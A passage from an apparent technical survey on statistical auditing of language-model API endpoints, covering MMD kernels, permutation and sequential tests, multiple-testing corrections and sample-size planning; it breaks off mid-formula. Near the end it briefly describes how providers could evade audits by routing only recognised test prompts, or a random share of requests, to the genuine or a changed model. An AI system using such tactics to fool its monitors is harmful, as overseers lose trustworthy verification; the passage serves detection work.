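In theory, the best kernel gives an MMD of zero only when P and Q are identical. Gretton and colleagues prove that universal kernels have this property. A kernel is universal if functions built from its features can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of the data. For a finite set of completions, it is enough that no completion's feature list is a weighted sum of the others', because the average features then determine the probability of every completion. The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are both universal, so a test using either will detect any difference between P and Q with enough samples.

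The Hamming kernel is not universal. Its features record which token is at each position, so their averages give only the token frequencies at each position. If two distributions have the same frequencies at every position, their maximum mean discrepancy under this kernel is zero, even if they combine the tokens differently.

For example, let P return AA or BB with probability ½ each, and let Q return AB or BA with probability ½ each. P and Q have no completion in common, but in both, each position is A half the time and B half the time. Two draws from P match at both positions or at neither, so they average one match, as do two draws from Q. A draw from P and a draw from Q always match at exactly one position, so a kernel that counts matching positions gives a squared MMD of 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. The one-hot kernel gives ½ + ½ − 0 = 1, because two draws from the same distribution are identical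 half the time and draws from different distributions never are.

The same thing can happen with meaningful text. Suppose the original model answers "Paris is in France" half the time and "Rome is in Italy" the other half, while the altered model answers "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" equally often. The Hamming MMD is zero even though every answer from the altered model is wrong.

Quantisation or a watermark is unlikely to produce such an exchange. Both change the probabilities of individual tokens, and these changes would have to cancel out at every position. They cannot cancel out at the first position, because the frequencies there are the complete distribution of the first token. A real change is therefore more likely to make the Hamming MMD small than zero, but it can still be small enough to miss, as the fp16 results below suggest.

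### Why the Hamming kernel does better in small samples

With unlimited samples, a universal kernel is guaranteed to detect any difference between the distributions, but auditors have only limited samples. Gretton and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the class of functions has to be "rich enough" to distinguish the distributions but "restrictive" enough for the estimate to converge quickly as the sample grows. The one-hot kernel had almost no power on the Wikipedia prompts because it is at the rich extreme.

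An artificial example shows how small the discrepancy can be. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens, choosing each independently from the same two options. The original model picks each option with probability 0.5, while the altered version picks the first with probability 0.6. On average, two completions from the original match at 25 positions, two from the altered version match at 26, and one from each match at 25. The squared Hamming MMD is therefore 25 + 26 − 2 × 25 = 1.

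With ten completions a side for a single prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate is also about 1, so the auditor could not tell a true value of 1 from chance. Averaging over 25 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2, which makes a value of 1 stand out clearly. The one-hot kernel counts only exact repeats, and the auditor would need about 18 million completions of one prompt, even from the altered model, to expect a single repeated pair.

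Real text is less favourable to the Hamming kernel than this, because positions are not independent and, once two completions have diverged, later matches are often common words that happen to line up. Still, every pair of completions provides a varying count of matches, which is far more informative than a one-hot score that is almost always zero.

Two classical tests, L1 and two-sample chi-squared, have the same weakness as the one-hot kernel, because they too depend on how often each completion appears. Let a and b be the number of times a completion appears in each of two samples of size N. The L1 statistic sums |a − b| / N over all observed completions, and the chi-squared statistic sums ((a − b)² − a − b) / (a + b), up to a constant factor. If no completion appears more than once across both samples, one count in every term is 1 and the other is 0. L1 is then always 2 and chi-squared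 is always 0, whatever the provider has done to the model.

### How the kernels compare in simulations

Gao and colleagues compared tests based on the Hamming, one-hot and all-substrings kernels with these two tests. Using five Llama and Mistral models and ten sets of 25 Wikipedia prompts, they tried to distinguish each fp32 model from its fp16, int8, nf4 and watermarked versions. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the Hamming test had the highest median power of the five tests across these four changes, at 77.4 per cent, but its power against fp16 was much lower.

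They tried the Levenshtein kernel separately on three of the models. The next table shows the power of three kernels for Llama-3 8B with an average of ten completions per prompt and a significance level of 0.05. The last column shows the rate at which the test rejected a second sample from the same fp32 model.

| Prompts | Kernel | Watermark | nf4 | int8 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
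| Wikipedia, five languages | Hamming | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia, five languages | Levenshtein | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia, five languages | One-hot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| HumanEval | Hamming | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| HumanEval | One-hot | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| UltraChat | Hamming | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| UltraChat | One-hot | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

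The Hamming kernel matches or beats the others in every row. The one-hot kernel's false positive rate is 0.01 on two of the prompt sets because completions seldom repeat there, so the statistic has the same value in almost every shuffle and the test rarely rejects. On HumanEval, where completions repeat more often, the rate is a normal 0.05. Neither kernel detects int8 quantisation on UltraChat at this sample size.

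Although edit distance is a sensible measure of how alike two texts are, the Levenshtein kernel has low power, probably because it takes the exponential of the negative distance, which shrinks very quickly. Two texts one edit apart have a similarity of 0.37, but at ten edits it is 0.00005, and at thirty it is about 10⁻¹³. Two 50-token continuations of the same Wikipedia snippet can easily be thirty edits apart, so nearly all pairs have a similarity close to zero and the kernel behaves much like the one-hot kernel. Dividing the distance by the length before taking the exponential might help, but Gao and colleagues report only the plain version.

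Completion length affects the other tests too. When Gao and colleagues fixed each sample at 250 completions and increased the length from 1 token to 50, the count-based tests gained a little power up to about five tokens and then lost most of their power. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of theirs. Exact matching is therefore a reasonable choice for very short answers.

The Hamming kernel performs best except against fp16. As the sample grew to 2,500 completions a side, other tests could reach full power against fp16, while the Hamming test improved only slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that fp16 and fp32 differ in ways that the Hamming kernel has trouble capturing. This did little harm to their own audit, which accepted fp16 anyway, but it shows that the kernel's weakness can matter in practice. An auditor with thousands of samples should consider running a one-hot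 test as well.

### Kernels that ignore wording

The Hamming kernel is sensitive to any change in wording, including changes the auditor may not care about. One alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, computes the MMD on embeddings of a model's outputs. One of its two kernels is linear, so the similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings and the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average embeddings. In an audit, such a kernel would give little weight to replacing words with synonyms, which is roughly what many watermarks do.

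Another approach is to ask questions that have only a few possible answers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audits agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Some APIs for agents return only the tool call, so there is no text for a test of wording to compare.

Each of their prompts offers the model several tools that do the same job. For example, one asks it to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm and offers four calendar functions with identical descriptions, named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. No tool is better than another, so the model's preference reflects its training. The researchers shuffle the tools for every request so that their order doesn't bias the results. They record which tool the model calls and treat a missing or malformed call as a separate answer. A prompt typically has four to six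 possible answers.

With so few possible answers, the one-hot kernel gets the repeated answers it needs. If a model answers a prompt 50 times and there are six possible answers, at least one of them must appear nine times or more. The squared MMD is then the squared difference between the two models' answer frequencies, summed over answers and prompts. The kernel is also universal on this set of answers, so any difference between the models' answer distributions makes the MMD positive. Because the statistic is a sum over prompts, the auditor can see which prompts contributed most to a rejection.

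Wang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 20 prompts, or 1,000 requests per endpoint. On 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, the test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The Hamming test did equally well. With five answers per prompt, AgentProv rejected only 66 per cent of the pairs, and with ten it rejected 94 per cent. On a smaller set of 12 models, the test made no errors after the researchers replaced every tool name with a random neutral string, so the result does not depend on familiar names.

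The two kernels gave different results when a provider added a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues compared each of five small models with three copies that had the same weights but an added system prompt: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The Hamming test rejected 10 of the 15 copies, including three of the five with the single-space prompt. An MMD test on embeddings of the answers rejected three, and AgentProv rejected one.

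The researchers count all of these rejections as false positives because the weights had not changed. But a hidden prompt that changes the text does make the null hypothesis false. The better kernel here depends on whether the auditor wants to know if the text has changed or if the provider is running another model.

Hidden prompts may be common enough for this to matter. Wang and colleagues compared token counts for 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers, and found that 44 per cent deviated from the model's official chat template. They then tested nine endpoints against local copies of the models. The Hamming test rejected eight, including all five with signs of a hidden prompt, and AgentProv rejected two. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running, so these results cannot show which test was right.

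AgentProv ignores wording, which is a disadvantage when the auditor is looking for quantisation. Wang and colleagues also tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Hamming test and AgentProv both accepted the two 8-bit models. At 4 bits, the Hamming test rejected both models, while AgentProv rejected Llama and accepted Qwen. Rounding the weights can change a model's wording without changing which calendar function it tends to call, and a watermark might do the same. To detect quantisation or a watermark, an auditor should compare the text itself if the API returns it.

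## Turning the discrepancy into a valid decision

An estimated squared MMD of 10/9 is hard to interpret by itself, because estimates vary around zero even when both samples come from the same model. The auditor needs to know how large the estimate gets by chance under the null hypothesis. They can find out by simulating estimates with samples from the reference, or by shuffling the completions they already have between the two samples. Either method gives a p-value.

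### Simulating the discrepancy from the reference

In the first method, the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the trusted copy and computes the squared MMD between them. Any discrepancy is due to chance, because both samples come from the same model. The p-value is roughly the share of these simulated values that are at least as large as the observed one. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 simulations for most of their experiments.

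This method requires almost unlimited access to the reference. With 250 completions on each side, 1,000 simulations use 500,000 completions. The auditor can reuse the simulated values for every endpoint, as long as the reference, the prompts and the sample size stay the same. Gao and colleagues also saved work by collecting a large pool of completions once and resampling from it. An auditor whose only reference is a stored sample from last month can't use this method.

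### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no extra completions. If the null hypothesis is true, all completions of a prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so the labels "trusted copy" and "endpoint" are interchangeable. The auditor pools the completions, then repeatedly reassigns the labels at random and recomputes the squared MMD. If the real labels give a larger value than nearly all the shuffled ones, this is evidence of a difference.

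The three cat sentences and three dog sentences from the previous section show how this works. Six sentences can be split into two groups of three in ten distinct ways. Separating the cats from the dogs gives the observed value, 10/9, as do two other splits, such as "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog ran" against the rest. Four splits give 0 and three give −10/9. Three of the ten splits therefore reach the observed value, so p = 0.30.

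No split gives a larger value than the real one, yet the p-value is far from significant. Even if the real split had been the only one to reach 10/9, p would have been 1/10, the smallest value possible with three samples a side. With four a side there are 35 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, and with five a side it is 0.008.

Hundreds of completions can be split in too many ways to list, so the auditor tries a random selection of splits. Gao and colleagues had warned that shuffling might reduce power, but when they repeated some of their experiments with 100 shuffles per test, they found power similar to the simulation method's.

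Both methods assume the completions are independent. If a provider repeats answers from a cache, the repeats are all in the endpoint's sample, but shuffling spreads them over both samples. The test may then reject even if the model is unchanged.

### Why to shuffle within each prompt

If the prompts in both samples are random draws from π, the auditor can shuffle all the prompt-completion pairs together, as Gao and colleagues do. But auditors often fix the number of requests per prompt or lose some requests to rate limits, and in either case this shuffling can produce a false rejection.

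Suppose the trusted copy returns ten completions for each of two prompts, while the endpoint returns 17 for the first and three for the second because some requests failed. Both models always give the same fixed answer to each prompt, so they are identical. If the auditor shuffles all 40 prompt-completion pairs together, the prompts are usually split more evenly between the two samples than in the real data, and the p-value is about 0.04. At a level of 0.05, the auditor would wrongly reject the endpoint because of its failed requests. If the auditor shuffles only among completions of the same prompt, every shuffle gives the observed discrepancy and p = 1.

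*Limitations of Randomization Tests in Finite Samples* (2025) requires the allowed shuffles to form a group, which means that another allowed shuffle can undo each one, and that doing two in a row is equivalent to doing a single allowed shuffle. The shuffles must also leave the distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. Shuffling within prompts meets both requirements, since under the null hypothesis completions of the same prompt are interchangeable, though completions of different prompts may not be.

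*Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) recommends the same approach for experiments that divide their subjects into groups. It adds that shuffling within groups typically raises power when the group helps predict the outcome. Completions depend heavily on their prompts, so an auditor can expect shuffling within prompts to raise power even when shuffling all the completions together would be valid.

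### Counting the observed arrangement

Suppose the auditor makes B random shuffles and b of them give a value at least as large as the observed one. The p-value should be

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

because the real labelling is also one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives this formula. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it comes out on top with probability 1/(B + 1). With 100 shuffles, this happens about 1 per cent of the time. An auditor who used b/B would then report a p-value of zero and reject at any level, however strict.

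*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that using b/B as the p-value is most harmful when combined with corrections for multiple tests. For example, an auditor who used b/B with 100 shuffles at a level of 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033 would have a false positive rate of 0.0099, three times the intended rate.

*permApprox* (2026) points out that the correct formula always gives a p-value that is a multiple of 1/(B + 1), so the auditor needs at least 300 shuffles before any result can fall below 0.0033. The same formula works for the simulation method. Gao and colleagues' written procedures use b/B, which makes no practical difference with 1,000 simulations and a significance level of 0.05 or 0.01.

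### Two acceptable references

An auditor who accepts either fp32 or fp16 has two references and needs a single verdict. Gao and colleagues test the endpoint against each, which gives p-values p₁ for fp32 and p₂ for fp16, and reject only if both are below the significance level α. This keeps the false positive rate at α or lower:

If the endpoint serves fp32, Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₁ < α) ≤ α.

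If it serves fp16, Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₂ < α) ≤ α.

The rule reduces power because an altered endpoint passes if either test misses the alteration. If each test detects it 60 per cent of the time, both detect it at most 60 per cent of the time, and only 36 per cent if their results are independent. In practice, the tests share the endpoint's sample, so their results tend to agree.

Gao and colleagues report much lower power under the two-reference rule. When they compared completions of Wikipedia prompts character by character, the test against fp32 alone detected a watermarked Llama-3 8B with a power of 0.62 at a level of 0.05. Under the two-reference rule, at the stricter level of 0.01 used in the audit, the power was 0.30. The stricter level explains part of the drop, and the 0.62 is an average over ten sets of prompts.

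The same rule works for a model with three or more official versions, but each additional version the auditor accepts can only reduce the test's power.

### Several prompt sets and repeated tests

Testing an endpoint on several prompt sets makes it more likely to fail by accident. Gao and colleagues tested the 8B models on Wikipedia, HumanEval and UltraChat, and an endpoint failed if any of the three tests rejected. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, and ran each test at 0.01/3. The probability of at least one false rejection is at most the sum of the three tests' false rejection probabilities, so it cannot exceed 0.01, whether or not the tests are independent.

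This correction makes the test much less likely to detect a change that only one prompt set reveals. On HumanEval alone, the test's rejection rate for a local int8 copy of Llama-3.1 8B was 45 per cent. It almost never rejected that copy on the other two prompt sets, and the overall rate after the correction was 12 per cent.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which audits services that resell access to models, uses the Cauchy combination test instead. The test converts each p-value to tan(π(0.5 − p)), which is very large when p is small, averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. For p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the combined p-value is 0.028. The Bonferroni correction would multiply the smallest p-value by three to get 0.06, which would not reject at the 0.05 level.

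The method also works well when a provider recognises some of the test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, because a few very small p-values can outweigh many ordinary ones. But a p-value close to 1 contributes a large negative number, and permutation p-values can be exactly 1, where the formula has no finite value. An auditor who combines permutation p-values this way has to cap them slightly below 1.

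Gao and colleagues' correction covers the prompt sets but not the number of endpoints. An auditor who tests 31 honest endpoints once each at a level of 0.01 has about a 27 per cent chance of making at least one false accusation, if the tests are independent.

Gao and colleagues reduced this risk in their main results by failing an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected. The tests are not independent, because their samples come from the same pool of completions. Even so, an endpoint serving the unmodified model would produce at most 0.1 false rejections in ten tests on average, so the probability of five or more is at most 0.02. If the tests were independent, such an endpoint would fail about once in 40 million audits.

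This rule checks whether a single test would reject at least half the time, which is stricter than checking whether P and Q differ. If each of ten independent tests detects an altered endpoint 70 per cent of the time, the endpoint fails 95 per cent of audits. If each test detects it 30 per cent of the time, it fails only 15 per cent. An auditor who wants to detect any difference would do better to combine the ten samples into one large test. The repeated rule suits an auditor who would rather overlook small differences, but the size of the differences it overlooks depends on the sample size, since larger samples make every difference easier to detect.

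### Calibration in practice

A test is well calibrated if its actual false positive rate matches the level the auditor chose. Gao and colleagues compared each of eight fp32 models with itself, token by token, at a level of 0.05. The false positive rates ranged from 0.04 to 0.07 and averaged about 0.056.

The results are less reassuring at the audit's level of 0.01. The audit applied the two-reference rule to local fp32 and fp16 copies, which the rule should reject at most 1 per cent of the time. Of the 16 reported rejection rates, 13 were 0.02 or lower. The other three were for Llama-3.1 8B, with 0.04 for each precision on UltraChat and 0.10, ten times the intended maximum, for fp32 on HumanEval. After the Bonferroni correction, the overall rate for that fp32 copy was still 0.06.

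Chance is an unlikely explanation. Gao and colleagues usually estimated rates from 100 simulations, and if the true rate were 0.01, the probability of ten or more rejections would be less than one in ten million. Reusing the same 1,000 simulated values for every test adds some error, but would normally leave the true rate between 0.005 and 0.017.

Resampling from a finite pool could also distort the rate. Gao and colleagues drew all their samples with replacement, from pools of 15,000 completions per prompt for fp32, 5,000 for the other local versions and about 250 for each API. This sometimes returns the same completion twice, and the two copies match at every position. These repeats do no harm if both samples come from one pool, because they are then as common between the samples as within them. But if the endpoint has its own pool, its repeats occur only within its sample, which raises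 the estimated discrepancy.

The previous section's artificial example, with 50 tokens and two equally likely options for each, shows roughly how large this effect is. With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, a pool of 250 raises the average estimate by 0.1, or half a standard deviation. That would increase the false positive rate from 0.05 to about 0.13. A pool of 15,000 raises the estimate by less than 0.002. Resampling may therefore have made some honest APIs look slightly worse, but it probably does not explain the 0.10 for fp32, whose cause remains unclear.

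An auditor can avoid this effect by using each completion only once. They should also run the whole procedure on the trusted copy in place of the endpoint, several hundred times if the level is 0.01, to see how often it rejects. *API-TAIL* (2026), a later test for substituted models, uses a pool of endpoints to calibrate its audits. It reports the highest false positive rate on any single unaltered endpoint, which is more useful than an average to an auditor about to accuse a particular provider. Across 17 Qwen and nine Gemma endpoints, the highest rates in its four sets of experiments were between 0.002 and 0.069, within its limit of 0.10.

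### Monitoring an endpoint over time

A provider can change a model at any time, so an auditor may want to keep testing. Thirty daily tests at a level of 0.05, each with new samples, would have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Adding new data to the old and testing again has a similar problem, which medical researchers face when they check a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates that if each test uses a level of 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 0.14 after five looks at the growing data, 0.25 after 20 and 0.37 after 100. This probability approaches 1 as the number of looks increases without limit.

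Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when monitoring language models that grade other models' output. Li describes the standard practice as comparing the grader's recent scores with human scores after every new observation, at a significance level of 0.05. This raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

If the auditor knows in advance how many tests they will run, they can use the Bonferroni correction again. For 12 monthly tests, a level of 0.05/12 keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year to at most 0.05. The correction becomes impractical for frequent checks. The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues allowed about half a million comparisons, and a level of 0.01 for each would have produced around 5,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when their statistic rose at least 12 standard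 deviations above its recent average. This threshold is cautious, but its false positive rate is unknown.

Sequential tests let the auditor check after every observation and stop whenever they like. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, construct one as a game in which the auditor bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and collects completions in pairs, x from the trusted copy and y from the endpoint. Before seeing each pair, they use the earlier ones to choose a function g, which gives every text a score between −½ and ½, and a stake λ. The new pair then multiplies their wealth by

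1 + λ(g(x) − g(y))

If P and Q are the same, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so no strategy can make the wealth grow on average. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 0.05. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens if P and Q are the same is at most α. If the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, their expected wealth is at least 20 times the probability of getting there. Since the expected wealth cannot exceed 1, that probability is at most 1/20.

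For example, suppose the trusted copy always writes about cats and the endpoint always writes about dogs. After the first pair, the auditor scores cat sentences ½ and dog sentences −½, and stakes half the wealth. Each further pair multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and after eight of these pairs the wealth passes 20. If both models wrote about cats half the time, a quarter of the pairs would multiply the wealth by 1.5, a quarter would halve it and the rest would leave it unchanged, so the average wealth would stay the same.

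In Shekhar and Ramdas's MMD version, g is an estimate of the witness function from the previous section. The kernel has to be bounded, so the auditor would divide the Hamming kernel by the completion length. The test needs no shuffling, and it stops sooner when the difference is larger, since the expected number of pairs is roughly inversely proportional to the squared MMD. The test also remains valid if every pair uses a new prompt, as long as both sides receive the same one. But to gain power from using different prompts, the auditor needs a kernel that captures similarities between answers to them.

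The auditor also needs a new reference completion for every pair, so a stored sample eventually runs out. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) describes a refinement for when the auditor has to stop before the wealth reaches 1/α. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least U/α. This raises power without breaking the guarantee, but two auditors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts.

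*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to raise an alarm once the data's distribution has shifted. Betting works less well when an endpoint is honest for months and then changes, because the bettor can lose most of their wealth during the honest months. If their wealth has fallen to 0.01, it has to grow 2,000-fold to reach the rejection threshold of 20. The auditor can limit this loss by starting a new game every month. With 12 games a year and a threshold of 240 for each, the risk of a false alarm over the year is at most 0.05.

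In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) extend the betting approach to tolerate small changes. They score each completion for a behaviour such as toxicity, and a neural network learns how to bet from earlier scores. They divide each factor by e^ε, where ε is the largest distance the auditor will accept between the two distributions of scores.

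Richter and colleagues first set ε to 0 and tried to detect models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 samples, they detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time. The false positive rate stayed below 0.05, but with only 24 repeats per model, that means at most one false alarm each. They then set ε to the distance between Llama-3 8B and the same model with different sampling parameters, and still detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run.

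An API auditor could similarly set ε to the distance between two unmodified copies of the model on different hardware, so that ordinary hardware variation would not count as a change. But the test covers only the behaviour that the auditor scores, so a quantised model that words its answers differently but is no more toxic would pass a toxicity test.

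## Choosing the number of samples

A valid test can still have almost no power if the samples are too small. Gretton and colleagues point out that no fixed sample size guarantees good power without assumptions about the two distributions, because the distributions may differ by too little for a test of that size to detect. The auditor therefore has to choose the smallest change they want to detect, then work out how many completions that takes.

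Many researchers copy an earlier budget, usually the 25 prompts with ten completions each that Gao and colleagues used. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which uses the MMD to rank the models that another model might derive from, keeps the same budget. That many samples is enough to detect some changes but far too few for others.

### An approximate rule for power

Suppose the auditor uses m prompts, collects n completions per prompt from each side, estimates the squared MMD for each prompt and averages the m estimates. The signal is d, the average of the true squared MMDs over the m prompts. The noise is the standard deviation of the average estimate when both sides serve the same model.

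To find the noise, start with a single prompt. Let a(y) be the average similarity of completion y to other completions from the model, and let ā be the average of a(y). The centred similarity of two completions is

k(y, y′) − a(y) − a(y′) + ā

The centred similarity has an average of zero, and its values for any two different pairs of completions are uncorrelated, even if the pairs share a completion. When P and Q are the same, replacing the ordinary similarities with centred ones doesn't change the estimate, because the subtracted terms cancel.

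Let σ be the standard deviation of the centred similarity. Each sample contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so its mean similarity has a variance of 2σ²/n(n−1). The third term of the estimate is twice the mean over n² pairs, which has a variance of 4σ²/n². The total is

4σ²/n(n−1) + 4σ²/n² ≈ 8σ²/n²

Averaging over m prompts divides the variance by m. The noise is therefore about 2.8σ/(n√m), and the ratio of signal to noise is

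R ≈ n√m · d / 2.8σ

In the earlier artificial example, with 50 tokens and two equally likely options for each, σ is about 3.5. With ten completions a side, the formula gives noise of about 1 for one prompt and 0.2 for 25 prompts, which matches the values given there.

If the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, the power is

power ≈ Φ(R − z)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and z is 1.64 for a significance level of 0.05 and 2.33 for 0.01. A power of 0.8 takes an R of about 2.5 at the 0.05 level and 3.2 at 0.01. At 0.01/3, the corrected level for three prompt sets, it takes about 3.6, or 43 per cent more completions per prompt than at 0.05.

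The rule is somewhat optimistic, for two reasons. First, the estimate for a single prompt has a long right tail under the null hypothesis, so the true rejection threshold is higher than the one calculated from a normal distribution. Averaging over 25 prompts removes most of this skew, but it still matters with few prompts or a strict significance level. Second, when P and Q differ, the estimate has a further source of variation that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. This variation is small when the difference is small, but it can keep the power below the predicted value when R is large.

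The rule also assumes that every prompt has exactly n completions on each side. Drawing prompts at random makes the counts uneven, which adds noise unrelated to the model. An auditor can avoid this by sending the same number of requests for every prompt.

### Checking the rule against simulations

Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B with 25 Wikipedia prompts, first with ten completions per prompt and then with 50, comparing the text character by character. We can estimate the signal-to-noise ratio, R, from each ten-completion result by solving the power formula for R. With 50 completions, R should be five times as large.

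| Change | Power at 10 per prompt | Implied R | Predicted power at 50 | Measured power at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int8 | 0.30 | 1.1 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |
| nf4 | 0.38 | 1.3 | above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Watermark | 0.62 | 2.0 | above 0.99 | 1.00 |

This is a lenient check, because multiplying R by five gives the test nearly full power against almost any change. The only visible miss is int8. Its measured power is an average over ten sets of prompts, and the standard error of 0.06 at ten completions means that power varied a good deal between sets. If the test had a power of only 0.10 on one set with ten completions, it would reach 0.57 on that set with 50. With full power on the other nine sets, the average would be 0.96.

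An auditor who plans for the average prompt set therefore runs some risk of having chosen a worse one.

### More prompts or more completions per prompt

If n stays the same, adding prompts raises R in proportion to √m. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that power rose steadily as they increased the number of prompts from 1 to 100 while keeping an average of ten completions per prompt.

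Adding completions to existing prompts uses requests more efficiently than adding prompts. Suppose the auditor in the int8 example can make 1,000 requests instead of 250. With 100 prompts and ten completions each, R doubles to 2.2 and the predicted power is 0.72. With 25 prompts and 40 completions each, R rises to 4.5 and the predicted power is above 0.99. The second design does better because only completions of the same prompt form useful pairs, and 40 completions form about 17 times as many pairs as ten.

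Using every request on one prompt would be a bad plan, even though the rule favours it. For a fixed total of N = nm requests, n√m equals N/√m, which is largest when m is 1. But d is an average, and prompts can differ greatly in how much they reveal. Gao and colleagues compared tokens using sets of 25 Wikipedia prompts, with each set in a single language. The power against int8 was 1.00 in French and Spanish, 0.27 in German, 0.24 in Russian and 0.11 in English. By the rule, an auditor who used only English prompts would need about six times as many completions per prompt to match the mixed set's power of 0.79.

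Suppose that only one prompt in five reveals the change. An auditor who picks a single prompt has an 80 per cent chance of missing the change, however many completions they collect. With five prompts, the chance that none of them reveals the change is 33 per cent, and with 25 it is 0.4 per cent.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports this trade-off for a different test, which compares only the first token of each answer. Five prompts sampled ten times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times, whereas the rule above would have favoured the single prompt by a factor of two. This suggests that the risk of a poor prompt can outweigh the gain from repetition, though it doesn't refute the rule, because the test's statistic is not an MMD.

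A sensible compromise is to choose enough prompts to cover the task, perhaps 25 to 50, and use any remaining budget to sample more completions of each.

### Length, characters and extra reference samples

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the Hamming test's power did not grow with completion length. If all positions in a completion were independent and equally affected by the change, doubling the length would double d and multiply σ by only √2, so R would grow with the square root of the length. Real text does not meet these conditions. Longer completions also cost more, so there is little reason to request them unless the auditor's own task involves long answers.

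The rule also shows how many extra completions make up for comparing characters instead of tokens. In eight of Gao and colleagues' combinations of model and change, neither the token test nor the character test has a power close to 0.05 or 1. In these, the implied R is 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for tokens as for characters. An auditor who sees only text should therefore plan on roughly twice as many completions per prompt as one who can compare tokens.

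Completions from a local copy are often much cheaper than those from the API, so it is tempting to collect more of them. If the auditor has a reference completions and b endpoint completions per prompt, the same calculation gives a noise for one prompt of about

1.4σ(1/a + 1/b)

When a and b both equal n, this is the earlier 2.8σ/n. As a grows without limit, the noise falls to 1.4σ/b, half its value when a equals b. An unlimited reference sample therefore helps no more than doubling both samples, and a moderately larger one gives most of the gain. Having four times as many reference completions as endpoint completions raises R by a factor of 1.6, and having ten times as many raises it by 1.8. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) derives the full distribution of the estimate for unequal sample sizes, both when P and Q are equal and when they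 differ.

In practice the gain may be smaller. Gao and colleagues kept the endpoint sample at 250 completions and increased the reference sample from 250 to 10,000. They describe the improvement in power as slight. By the formula, R should have nearly doubled, enough to raise a power of 0.30 to about 0.70. The test already had close to full power against some of the changes, so it had little room to improve there, but this does not explain the result for changes that were harder to detect. Extra reference samples may help a little, but it is safer to choose n without counting on them.

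### What an audit costs

With ten completions per prompt on Azure's Llama-3 70B, the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024, the Wikipedia test cost $0.14, HumanEval $0.83 and UltraChat $0.93. The last two cost more because they allowed 250 tokens per completion instead of 50. On the cheapest endpoint, Fireworks' Llama-3 8B, all three tests together cost less than $0.02 with the same number of completions. Gao and colleagues estimate that each test would still cost less than $5 with 50 completions per prompt, which was enough to detect every change in the table above.

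These prices are for one test. To repeat each test on ten samples, they aimed to collect about 250 completions per prompt from every endpoint, 25 times as many as one test uses. At the same rates, this would cost $3.50 for Wikipedia on the Azure endpoint and about $23 for UltraChat.

Costs add up when the auditor tests often. Chauvin and colleagues priced hourly monitoring with several methods, using the API prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tested how well each method detected small modifications, such as brief fine-tuning, to nine open-weight models. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With greedy decoding, an MMD test costing $67 a year, or less than a cent per check, reached 0.88. At $2.20 a year, it reached only 0.61.

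Reasoning models are more expensive to audit, because providers usually charge for the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, each completion costs about 100 times as much as a 50-token completion without reasoning.

### When only some requests go to a changed model

The calculations so far assume that the change affects every request. A provider might instead send a share e of requests, chosen at random, to a changed model with distribution Q′, and the rest to the genuine one. Cai and colleagues describe this as a way to evade audits. The endpoint distribution is then a mixture:

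Q = (1 − e)P + eQ′

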